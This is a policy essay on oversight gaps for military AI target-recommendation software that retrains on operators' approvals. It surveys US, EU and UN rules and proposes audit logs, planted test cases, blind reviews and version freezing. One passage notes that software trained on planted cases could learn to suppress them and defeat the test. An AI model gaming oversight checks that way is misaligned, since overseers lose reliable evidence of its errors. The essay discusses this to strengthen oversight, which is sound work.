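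The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, also extends beyond weapons and explicitly includes decision-support systems. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it isn't legally binding.

The declaration addresses learning more directly than Directive 3000.09 does. It calls on states to use processes such as monitoring to ensure that critical safety features haven't degraded in military AI that learns or updates continuously. This test is close to the directive's, but it also covers software that isn't part of a weapon. It has the same weakness, because a block on protected sites can keep working while the ranking gets worse. Since monitoring is enough, the declaration doesn't require a new review at any particular point.

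Another paragraph says that, to reduce the risk of automation bias, states should train people who use or approve military AI. Training is meant to deal with operators who trust the machine too much, and monitoring with machines that change, but the declaration doesn't address machines that change because their operators trusted them too much.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. More recently, they have done so in a group of governmental experts, the GGE on LAWS. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft dated 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon working together with other technology as a single system, which can find, choose and attack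 a target while no person intervenes in those steps.

Software that recommends targets for a person to approve doesn't fit this description, because a person intervenes before the attack. That is true, at least formally, even if the operator clicks "accept" by reflex.

The definition remained contentious until the end. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists further suggestions from the chair on that paragraph as late as 31 August 2026. In a working paper for the same session, ICRC (2026) called the definition the foundation for all the provisions that follow and urged states not to narrow it. If that is right, any requirements on operators' training or their trust in machines apply only to weapons that fit the definition.

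According to a UN transcript, the group's chair later told delegates that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. But its members didn't all agree on the effect of the draft's phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", as ThePrint quoted it in March. A second UN transcript records Türkiye's statement that references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law and don't require constant direct control over a weapon.

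The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. States gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They didn't agree to negotiate a treaty, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of the year. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, citing Reuters) reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked it.

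The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument is "still open", according to A News. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons, which could well include a weapon that retrains itself in the field. The outcome matters less for software that recommends targets to a person, because even a strong treaty would leave such software out unless the group widens its definition.

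### Bills and defence acts in Congress

American legislation has mostly followed the same boundary. The 2024 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain the reasons. The 2025 act adds a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires notice of any waiver under the directive. These provisions give Congress more information, but only about systems and decisions that the directive covers, so Congress would receive no waiver notice for a headquarters recommender that never needed approval.

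Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. It would ban the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, according to CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the 2027 defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). A Senate committee then approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

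In October 2026 the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the 2027 act, which suggests that neither Slotkin's limits nor Kelly's provision had yet become law.

If Congress passed both, a force could comply by having a person authorise every strike. That is a worthwhile protection against weapons that kill without authorisation, but targeting software that learns from operators already has a person authorising strikes. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) also conclude in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the steps in Congress leave important gaps in the protection of civilians.

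### What the EU requires of civilian software

The EU's AI Act of 2024 shows that legislators can write rules for software that learns from its users. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including some that employers use to select job applicants and some that police use to assess evidence.

Article 12 requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the data the system later learns from, and to address any such feedback loop with suitable measures.

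That describes the main problem with training on approvals fairly well. The article gives no method for breaking the loop, so a developer still has to choose one and show that it works.

Article 2 excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the preamble, international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. EU members have kept responsibility for national security, which is a good constitutional reason for the exclusion. But neither Article 36 of the protocol nor the Geneva text contains an equivalent of the Act's Article 15 for the excluded software.

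### Reviewed in January, retrained until June

Suppose an American headquarters uses a recommender that runs on a server, and a person approves each nomination. The headquarters reviews the recommender in January, and developers retrain it every month on operators' approvals. By June it has changed five times, but none of these rules clearly requires anyone to review it again.

| Rule | Covers this recommender? | New review in June? | Feedback loops |
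|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Probably not | No, unless it counts as part of a weapon system | No explicit rule |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Disputed, and the US isn't a party | For parties, only if the June version counts as new | No explicit rule |
| JSP 936 | Only in a British headquarters | A matter for those managing the system's risks | Relevant to its principle on bias and harm |
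| Political Declaration | Yes, but not binding | No, monitoring can be enough | Treats learning and automation bias separately |
| Geneva expert group's text | No, because a person approves | No | Outside its scope |
| EU AI Act | No, military use is excluded | No | Explicit rule, for civilian systems |

The answer changes if the army builds the same recommender into a gun that fires only at targets the operator selects. The gun is a semi-autonomous weapon, so all five updates would need appropriate testing under Directive 3000.09. The directive also requires a legal review when the Pentagon modifies such a weapon. Read literally, it could require five legal reviews by June, but it doesn't define how large a change must be to count as a modification.

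If the gun can also select and engage targets without the operator, and isn't one of the exempt types, the senior officials must approve it again once it falls outside what they approved in January. Small changes can add up to that. Say that 10 percent of the recommender's nominations rested on a single phone link in January, and that each monthly update raises the share by 4 percentage points because operators readily approve such cases. Someone comparing June with May may see the rise from 26 to 30 percent as minor, but the share has tripled since January. The directive rightly uses the approved version as the standard of comparison, but it sets no numerical threshold for a substantial difference.

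The directive doesn't define "algorithm", so a contractor could also argue that the algorithm hasn't changed. The code and the training method are the same as in January, and only the numbers that the model learned are different. An official could reply, more convincingly, that those numbers determine which targets the weapon selects, so they are part of the algorithm in any sense that matters for safety.

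A comparable civilian system classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act might not need a new assessment in June either. Article 43 exempts changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment, and monthly retraining could qualify. But the developer would have had to describe those changes in January, and Article 15 would have required measures against feedback loops before the first operator's approval was added to the training data.

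## Proposals for logging and reviewing overrides

Even if no rule requires a new review in June, a headquarters can check whether five rounds of retraining have made its recommender worse. To do so, it needs a record of what operators saw and did, and people with time to study it.

Several bodies want armed forces to keep such records. GC REAIM (2025), an international commission on responsible military AI, recommends audit trails that cover a system's whole life. In the second part of their essay, Annett and Giordano propose "auditable decision logs" but do not specify what goes into them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) asks states to develop common practices for auditing, reporting and reviewing attacks afterwards. It also calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until stronger safeguards exist. REAIM's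 *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, a blueprint from a series of summits on military AI, includes the aim that staff be able to explain and trace the software's outputs.

These proposals are about military AI but contain little detail on method. The detailed methods come mostly from medicine, aviation and software engineering, and the idea that they apply to targeting is largely an inference.

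### What a useful log holds

| Field | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Model version and threshold | Whether a change in operators' decisions began with a new version |
| What the operator saw, including the score, images and place on the list | Whether a sharp image or a high position wins approval when the evidence is weak |
| What the software withheld | Kinds of nomination that have disappeared since the last version |
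| Evidence the operator opened | Approvals based on the summary alone |
| Time spent | Shifts that speed up as the night goes on |
| The operator's judgement before and after seeing the advice | How often the advice changes her mind, and in which direction |
| Reason for the choice | Whether a rejection concerned the target's identity, the neighbours or a lack of aircraft |
| The operator's role and circumstances | Whether one team's habits explain a pattern |
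| Later outcome, with "unknown" as an option | Which approvals and rejections were mistaken |

Suppose version 6 of the software gives a warehouse a score of 0.93. Before seeing the score, the analyst records "unsure". She then reads the summary but doesn't open the video, changes her answer to "rocket store" after 15 seconds, and gives "fits the pattern" as her reason. Troops later find furniture inside. The full log entry shows that she probably relied on the score, which reviewers couldn't tell from a log that recorded only "approved". They can then search for similar approvals.

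The logged fields are most useful in combination, because the time a file stays open is not a reliable measure of how carefully the operator reviewed it. Fifteen seconds may be enough if she studied the same building the day before, and a file can stay open for ten minutes while she is away from her desk.

GC REAIM gives the most specific list for military systems. It proposes that audit trails record the points where people intervene, the model's configuration, its training and validation data, software patches, contextual metadata and outputs. Reviewers could then establish which version produced a nomination. The list doesn't explicitly include withheld nominations, the evidence an operator opened or her view before she saw the advice, although "contextual metadata" could cover some of this. Singh and colleagues propose a medical record that adds the action taken and the later outcome,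 but it has no field for what the clinician read or how long she took.

An ICRC report on decision-support tools finds uncertainties, assumptions and biases in the tool, in its user and in the interaction between them. This is a reason to log how operators respond to the software's outputs as well as the outputs themselves.

A Patriot accident during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, described in a 2026 paper on AI in warfare by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, shows how an incomplete log could mislead reviewers. After a Patriot unit shot down a friendly Tornado jet, the US Army had crews keep their launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. A tactical director later ordered launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, but the system engaged automatically and caused a second friendly-fire accident. He either hadn't known or had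 forgotten that his order would have this effect. A log containing only his order would make it look as if he had decided to fire. Reviewers would also need to know what mode the system was in and what he was trying to do.

Software can fill in most of these fields automatically. The operator has to make an effort to record the reason and the first judgement, so a headquarters might ask for them in only a random tenth of cases.

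### Planted test cases

A planted test case is a nomination with a known right answer that testers insert among the real ones to see whether operators catch errors. They might take an old picture of a crane truck, label it a rocket launcher and build a believable file around it. The operators know that such tests happen but not which files are tests. Airports test security screeners the same way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

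The nearest published suggestion from the defence world is in *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together* (Bellotti, 2021). Bellotti, an engineer at a defence software company, describes how Google began to trigger errors deliberately in its own internal services. Some of its worst failures had occurred because design teams assumed those services were perfect and didn't plan for a breakdown. Google was testing whether other systems could cope with a fault, whereas a planted nomination tests a person's judgement. But the same reasoning applies, since people stop guarding against errors they hardly ever see.

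Suppose testers insert 50 planted errors in a month and operators catch 40. The best estimate of the catch rate is 80 percent, but a different 50 cases could have given a somewhat different result. The standard error measures that uncertainty:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057

A rough 95 percent confidence interval, using 1.96 standard errors in each direction, is 69 to 91 percent. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, is 67 to 89 percent. In a month with 100 real errors, operators with catch rates in that range would wrongly approve 11 to 33 of them. The test therefore shows that operators catch most errors of the planted kind, but it is too small to give a precise miss rate.

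Changes are harder to measure. If operators catch 35 of 50 the next month, the catch rate appears to have fallen by ten points, but the true change could be anything from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 7. Testers would need about 290 planted errors in each period for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall from 80 to 70 percent. A small headquarters would have to combine several months of results to detect a fall of that size, though it would notice a drop to 20 out of 50 immediately.

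The confidence interval accounts only for chance, and a badly chosen set of test cases can cause a much larger error. In the earlier example, operators rejected 90 percent of crude errors and 20 percent of deceptive ones. If testers planted 43 crude errors and 7 deceptive ones, operators would catch about 40 of the 50, giving an interval of 67 to 89 percent. But after retraining, the software made 10 crude errors and 80 deceptive ones, and operators caught only 25 of those 90, or 28 percent. The true rate is far below the interval because the mix of planted errors no longer matches the mix of real ones. Testers therefore need to report the catch rate for each kind of error separately and update the test cases after every retraining, preferably using errors that outcome checks have revealed.

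The average can also hide differences between operators. If five operators each receive ten planted errors, and four catch every one while the fifth catches none, the catch rate is 80 percent, but a fifth of the real nominations go to the operator who caught none. Testers should also plant correct nominations, because otherwise an operator who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Adding 50 planted files a month gives operators who handle 1,000 nominations 5 percent more work, and somebody has to build the files. The worst risk is that a planted target leads to a real strike. To prevent this, the software would have to withdraw each planted file as soon as the operator decided, and a separate block would have to stop the file from reaching a weapons crew. An operator may also treat a real file carelessly because she suspects it is a test. Running the tests in exercises avoids both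 dangers, but people probably check more carefully when they know they are in an exercise.

Test results are more useful if someone has decided beforehand what counts as a bad result. Bellotti recommends an "error budget", the number of errors that can occur in a given period before the mission is in danger. She admits that armed forces will find it hard to set one honestly, and notes that 90 percent accuracy, which sounds high, would mean ten mistakes in 100 missile launches. A headquarters could, for instance, decide to suspend batch approvals if it caught fewer than half of the deceptive errors in tests.

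### Second opinions

Reviewing only overrides would miss every wrongly approved target, because nobody overrode those nominations. In a blind second review, another analyst looks for these errors by judging a random sample of approved targets from the raw evidence, without seeing the software's score or the first operator's decision.

In the earlier example, operators who checked only a quarter of the files approved 980 nominations, of which 80 were wrong. Reviewers who catch four errors in five would find six or seven in a sample of 100 approvals. If the software had improved and operators were checking every file, only 5 of the 980 approvals would be wrong, and reviewers would usually find none. But finding no errors in 100 approvals is also compatible with an error rate of about 3 percent, or roughly 30 wrong approvals a month. The true rate could be a little higher because reviewers miss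 some errors.

Medicine already uses this method. In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a hospital where doctors use AI to look for bleeding in head scans and a senior radiologist audits the recorded diagnoses. A second review takes skilled people away from other work. When the analysts disagree, somebody has to find out who is right, and if both have the same blind spot, they reach the same wrong answer.

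If the operator records a judgement before the software's advice appears, reviewers can compare it with her final answer. She studies the evidence, records "military", "civilian" or "unsure", and then sees the software's score. If she changes her answer, the advice probably influenced her. If she and the software agreed from the start, reviewers don't count her final answer as deference. The aircraft study of West Point cadets collected first answers in this way.

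In targeting, a nomination is a form of advice even if the score is hidden, because the analyst knows that the software picked this building out of thousands. To get an independent judgement, testers would have to mix nominated buildings with others below the threshold and not tell her which are which. The extra step also takes time, and a busy operator can avoid it by answering "unsure" every time. The face-judging experiments also suggest that her first answer may already reflect some of the software's bias.

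### Finding out what the strike hit

Two analysts can agree on a target and both be wrong, so some decisions need to be checked against outcomes. Singh and colleagues propose such checks for medicine, and Human Rights Watch wants states to develop practices for military AI that include post-action review. Annett and Giordano want armed forces to keep validating their strategy and its consequences against real conditions, and warn that pressure for speed tempts them to skip this. Independent evidence might come from troops who reach the site, captured documents or interviews with residents.

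The most common objection is that nobody learns the outcome of many strikes. Suppose a force carries out 200 strikes and establishes what 40 of them hit, and 4 of those 40 were mistakes. It might report an error rate of 10 percent. But from these figures alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 2 percent (if the other 160 strikes all hit valid targets) to 82 percent (if they were all mistakes), though neither extreme is likely.

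This is a good reason to choose strikes for investigation at random. If investigators had chosen those 40 strikes at random and established what happened in each, the 95 percent interval for the error rate would be about 4 to 23 percent, which is still wide but much narrower than 2 to 82 percent. Investigating only the strikes that journalists or relatives complain about would probably make the error rate look too high, and investigating only places that friendly troops can reach could distort it in either direction. When investigators can't reach a selected site, they should record the outcome as "unknown" and keep the strike in the count, because counting unknown outcomes as successes would hide mistakes.

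Reviewers can often check a rejected nomination without visiting the site. If an analyst decides that a nominated warehouse holds furniture, reviewers can use a camera to see whether rockets leave it over the following weeks. Surveillance time is scarce, however, and fighters may move any rockets before the camera returns.

Reviewers also have to judge a decision separately from its outcome, because the legal test is what the commander could reasonably expect. A careful officer may strike a warehouse on strong evidence that it holds rockets and turn out to be wrong, while a careless officer may turn out to be right. Because the log records which evidence each officer opened, reviewers can criticise the careless one even if his strike hit rockets.

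### Operators who approve nearly everything

A computer can easily list operators with unusually high approval rates. Their approvals may carry little information, as Singh and colleagues argue about clinicians, but a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. A commander who sees only files that good analysts have already checked should approve nearly all of them.

Planted errors can reveal differences between analysts that approval rates don't show. Suppose two analysts handle similar files and each approves 98 percent of real nominations. If one catches 9 of 10 planted errors and the other catches 2 of 10, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few cases. The second analyst may need training, rest or fewer files.

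An override quota would be a mistake. If a commander requires everyone to reject at least 5 percent of nominations, an operator with 1,000 files has to reject 50. If only 20 are wrong and she catches them all, she still needs 30 more. She can meet the quota by rejecting minor targets or moving an aim point by a metre. The override rate then looks acceptable, but if developers train on the log, 30 sound nominations become examples of what not to recommend. A headquarters can avoid this by judging operators on the errors they catch, and never on how often they override.

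Reviewing rejections too closely can discourage operators from making them. If every rejection leads to a meeting with a superior while an approval takes one click, operators will soon learn to approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which people corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when correcting them took extra work. A threat to an operator's career would presumably have a stronger effect. To avoid favoring approval, reviewers can ask operators to explain the same percentage of approvals as of rejections, chosen at random.

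Aviation deals with this fear by separating learning from punishment. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. A targeting staff could do the same for most errors, but it couldn't promise confidentiality where an approval may have been a war crime. GC REAIM wants incident reports on malfunctions and anomalies, as well as an internal channel for reporting violations of law, ethics or policy. Separating the two channels might help, but officers will probably stay silent if they fear that an incident report could lead to an inquiry into a violation.

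### Testing a new version before operators use it

For systems that learn from use, GC REAIM recommends more frequent testing and checks after significant updates. A stricter method is to freeze each model version. For example, operators keep using version 6 while developers train version 7 on a separate computer. After reviewers have tested version 7, a named officer decides whether to release it. Version 6 stays available in case version 7 has to be withdrawn.

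Reviewers can test the new version on cases with known answers that developers haven't used for training. They can also run both versions on last month's raw data and compare the lists they produce. Suppose 60 places on the old list are missing from the new one, and analysts check 20 of them at random. If 6 were probably valid targets, retraining has removed useful nominations along with bad ones. Singh and colleagues advise sampling what the system has stopped recommending, and this comparison makes that more efficient because reviewers start with the places where the versions disagree. They should also compare the new version with the January version, since each monthly change may be small. The comparison can't reveal targets that every version has missed, so someone also has to look at some raw video that produced no nominations.

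Freezing versions delays corrections. If version 6 mistakes ambulances for launchers, nobody should have to wait three weeks for the next release. A fixed rule that blocks nominations near hospitals can go into service the same day without retraining the model. Developers may also tune new versions to a test they have seen too often, so reviewers have to replace some of the test cases regularly.

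A frozen model also goes out of date. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Maven's computer vision initially had representative training data only from the Middle East and Afghanistan. It was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine after Russia's invasion, and developers had to add new satellite images of Ukraine to its training data. The example is a good argument for retraining, but it doesn't show that developers need to retrain on operators' approvals, because the remedy was new images of Ukraine.

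The group also wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a "model card", a document listing its training data and known gaps, the conditions in which testers have validated it, its known failures, and the uses for which it is unsuitable. That would give an operator a much better idea of when to distrust a nomination. But the card would describe the system as sold, and repeated retraining could make it wrong, so the developers would have to revise it for each new version.

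Certification and version testing both work better if the force keeps its oversight log separate from the training data. This follows from the distinction Wilson and colleagues draw between learning loops and oversight. Developers have good reason not to train on overrides made because no aircraft was available, but 200 such overrides in a month may show an overseer that the headquarters is nominating far more targets than it can handle. If developers and overseers share one file, that evidence disappears when the developers clean it.

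Planted cases also have to stay out of training, or the software may learn to lower their scores until they no longer reach operators, which would defeat the test. The force can keep a complete log that nobody may alter and let developers request selected records from it. This requires more storage, tighter access rules and staff to handle the requests. The log can't be completely separated from development, because developers need to learn about the errors that reviewers find, but a person decides which lessons to pass on.

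### Minimum times and checkpoints

All these methods except the first judgement can be used after a decision or separately from it, so they needn't slow an urgent strike. Other proposals would change what happens while the operator is deciding.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require a five-second window for human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive it if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay would be exempt. The group argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. One of its sources for such times is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, whose task is very different from classifying a warehouse. The group itself notes that operators couldn't properly assess and override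 a recommendation in Patriot engagements of ten seconds or less. It claims only that oversight is impossible without some time, not that five seconds guarantees real oversight, and it adds that operators also need training, a display that explains the recommendation and a command culture in which scrutiny is expected.

The proposed five-second minimum was designed for autonomous weapons and would do little for decision support. Lavender's users described 20-second checks, which are already four times as long. A legal minimum can also become the normal time if staff treat meeting it as proof that they have done their duty.

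Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) proposes three tests written specifically for targeting recommendations. The comprehension test covers both the software's logic and its shortcomings, such as an inability to tell a weapon from a shovel. The time test requires enough time for a real legal assessment, though the article calls only for realistic standards and gives no number. The legal agency test requires that a person make the final decision and be able to dismiss even a recommendation with high statistical confidence.

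A reviewer could apply all three tests by picking a recent approval, questioning the operator about it, and checking her answers against the log. If she says she checked the video but the log shows she never opened it, she probably made up her explanation afterwards. The third test is harder to apply to a single case, because having a reject button doesn't show that an operator is willing to use it. Planting errors with very high scores would show whether she is.

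Annett and Giordano propose mandatory human checkpoints at defined "escalation thresholds", with closer human involvement where the risk is higher. In targeting, one threshold could be a certain number of expected civilian deaths. It would depend on the software's estimate, so if the software failed to count families living in a building, a proposed strike there wouldn't trigger the checkpoint. Annett and Giordano also propose review cycles that the organisation enforces, so that busy staff can't skip them.

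The final approval may also be the wrong place for a checkpoint. Annett and Giordano argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) that by the time an AI prompts someone to approve or veto a specific strike, it is already far too late. If they are right, the log has to begin well before the approval and record who set the threshold, who chose the data feeds and who released the current version.

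Some officers will reply that combat leaves no time for any of this, which may be true for a crew under rocket fire. But Human Rights Watch argues that a force can't choose a method of attack that leaves less time for verification and then use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. That argument is persuasive when the targets are buildings that will still be there tomorrow, but less so when a launcher is about to fire, because the enemy has imposed the deadline. If the log recorded why a decision was urgent, reviewers could check how often the deadline was real.

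### Who does the reviewing

Gaube and colleagues insist that an organisation has to assign people to oversight, train them and give them time. They divide the work into three layers. Some people correct individual outputs as they appear, others study patterns over weeks and redesign or retrain the system, and compliance staff enforce the rules. Their framework is for AI in general, but in a targeting headquarters the operator would be in the first layer, a team with access to the whole log would be in the second, and an inspector or military lawyer would be in the third. GC REAIM also recommends legal audits after a system enters service, partly because the law and its interpretation can change.

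The reviewers shouldn't report to the officer whose output they measure, since a commander under pressure for more targets has reason to dislike an audit that slows the work. Outside review would be more independent, but Human Rights Watch lists classification and proprietary secrets among the causes of opacity in these systems. An outsider can't judge an approval without the evidence, which may reveal an informant or a tapped phone.

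Some outside checks are possible despite secrecy. Inspectors or members of a parliamentary committee with security clearance could read complete files. The force could also publish totals, such as the number of planted errors its operators caught and the number of approvals that reviewers thought wrong. These totals would not reveal any target, although an enemy might learn which disguises work from a breakdown by type of error. The public would still have to trust that the tests were fair, which is a good reason to let outsiders with clearance choose the planted cases and draw the samples for review.

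Shared standards would make such figures comparable between armed forces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) recommends that states consider whether decision-support systems need their own multilateral process, and that policymakers commission research on gaps in knowledge about these systems. Error rates from planted cases and blind reviews would fill one of the largest gaps.

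These reviews would take a small headquarters considerable work. If it handles 1,000 nominations a month at ten minutes each, the original decisions take about 167 hours. Building 50 planted cases at an hour each, having operators judge them, reviewing 100 approvals and examining 20 withheld nominations would take about 178 hours, slightly more than the decisions themselves. But the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its own size, not on how many decisions it is drawn from. A headquarters with 30,000 nominations a month would therefore learn about as much from the same 178 hours, which would add less than 4 percent to its 5,000 hours of work. Forces that use software to produce the most targets thus have the weakest case for saying they lack time for review.
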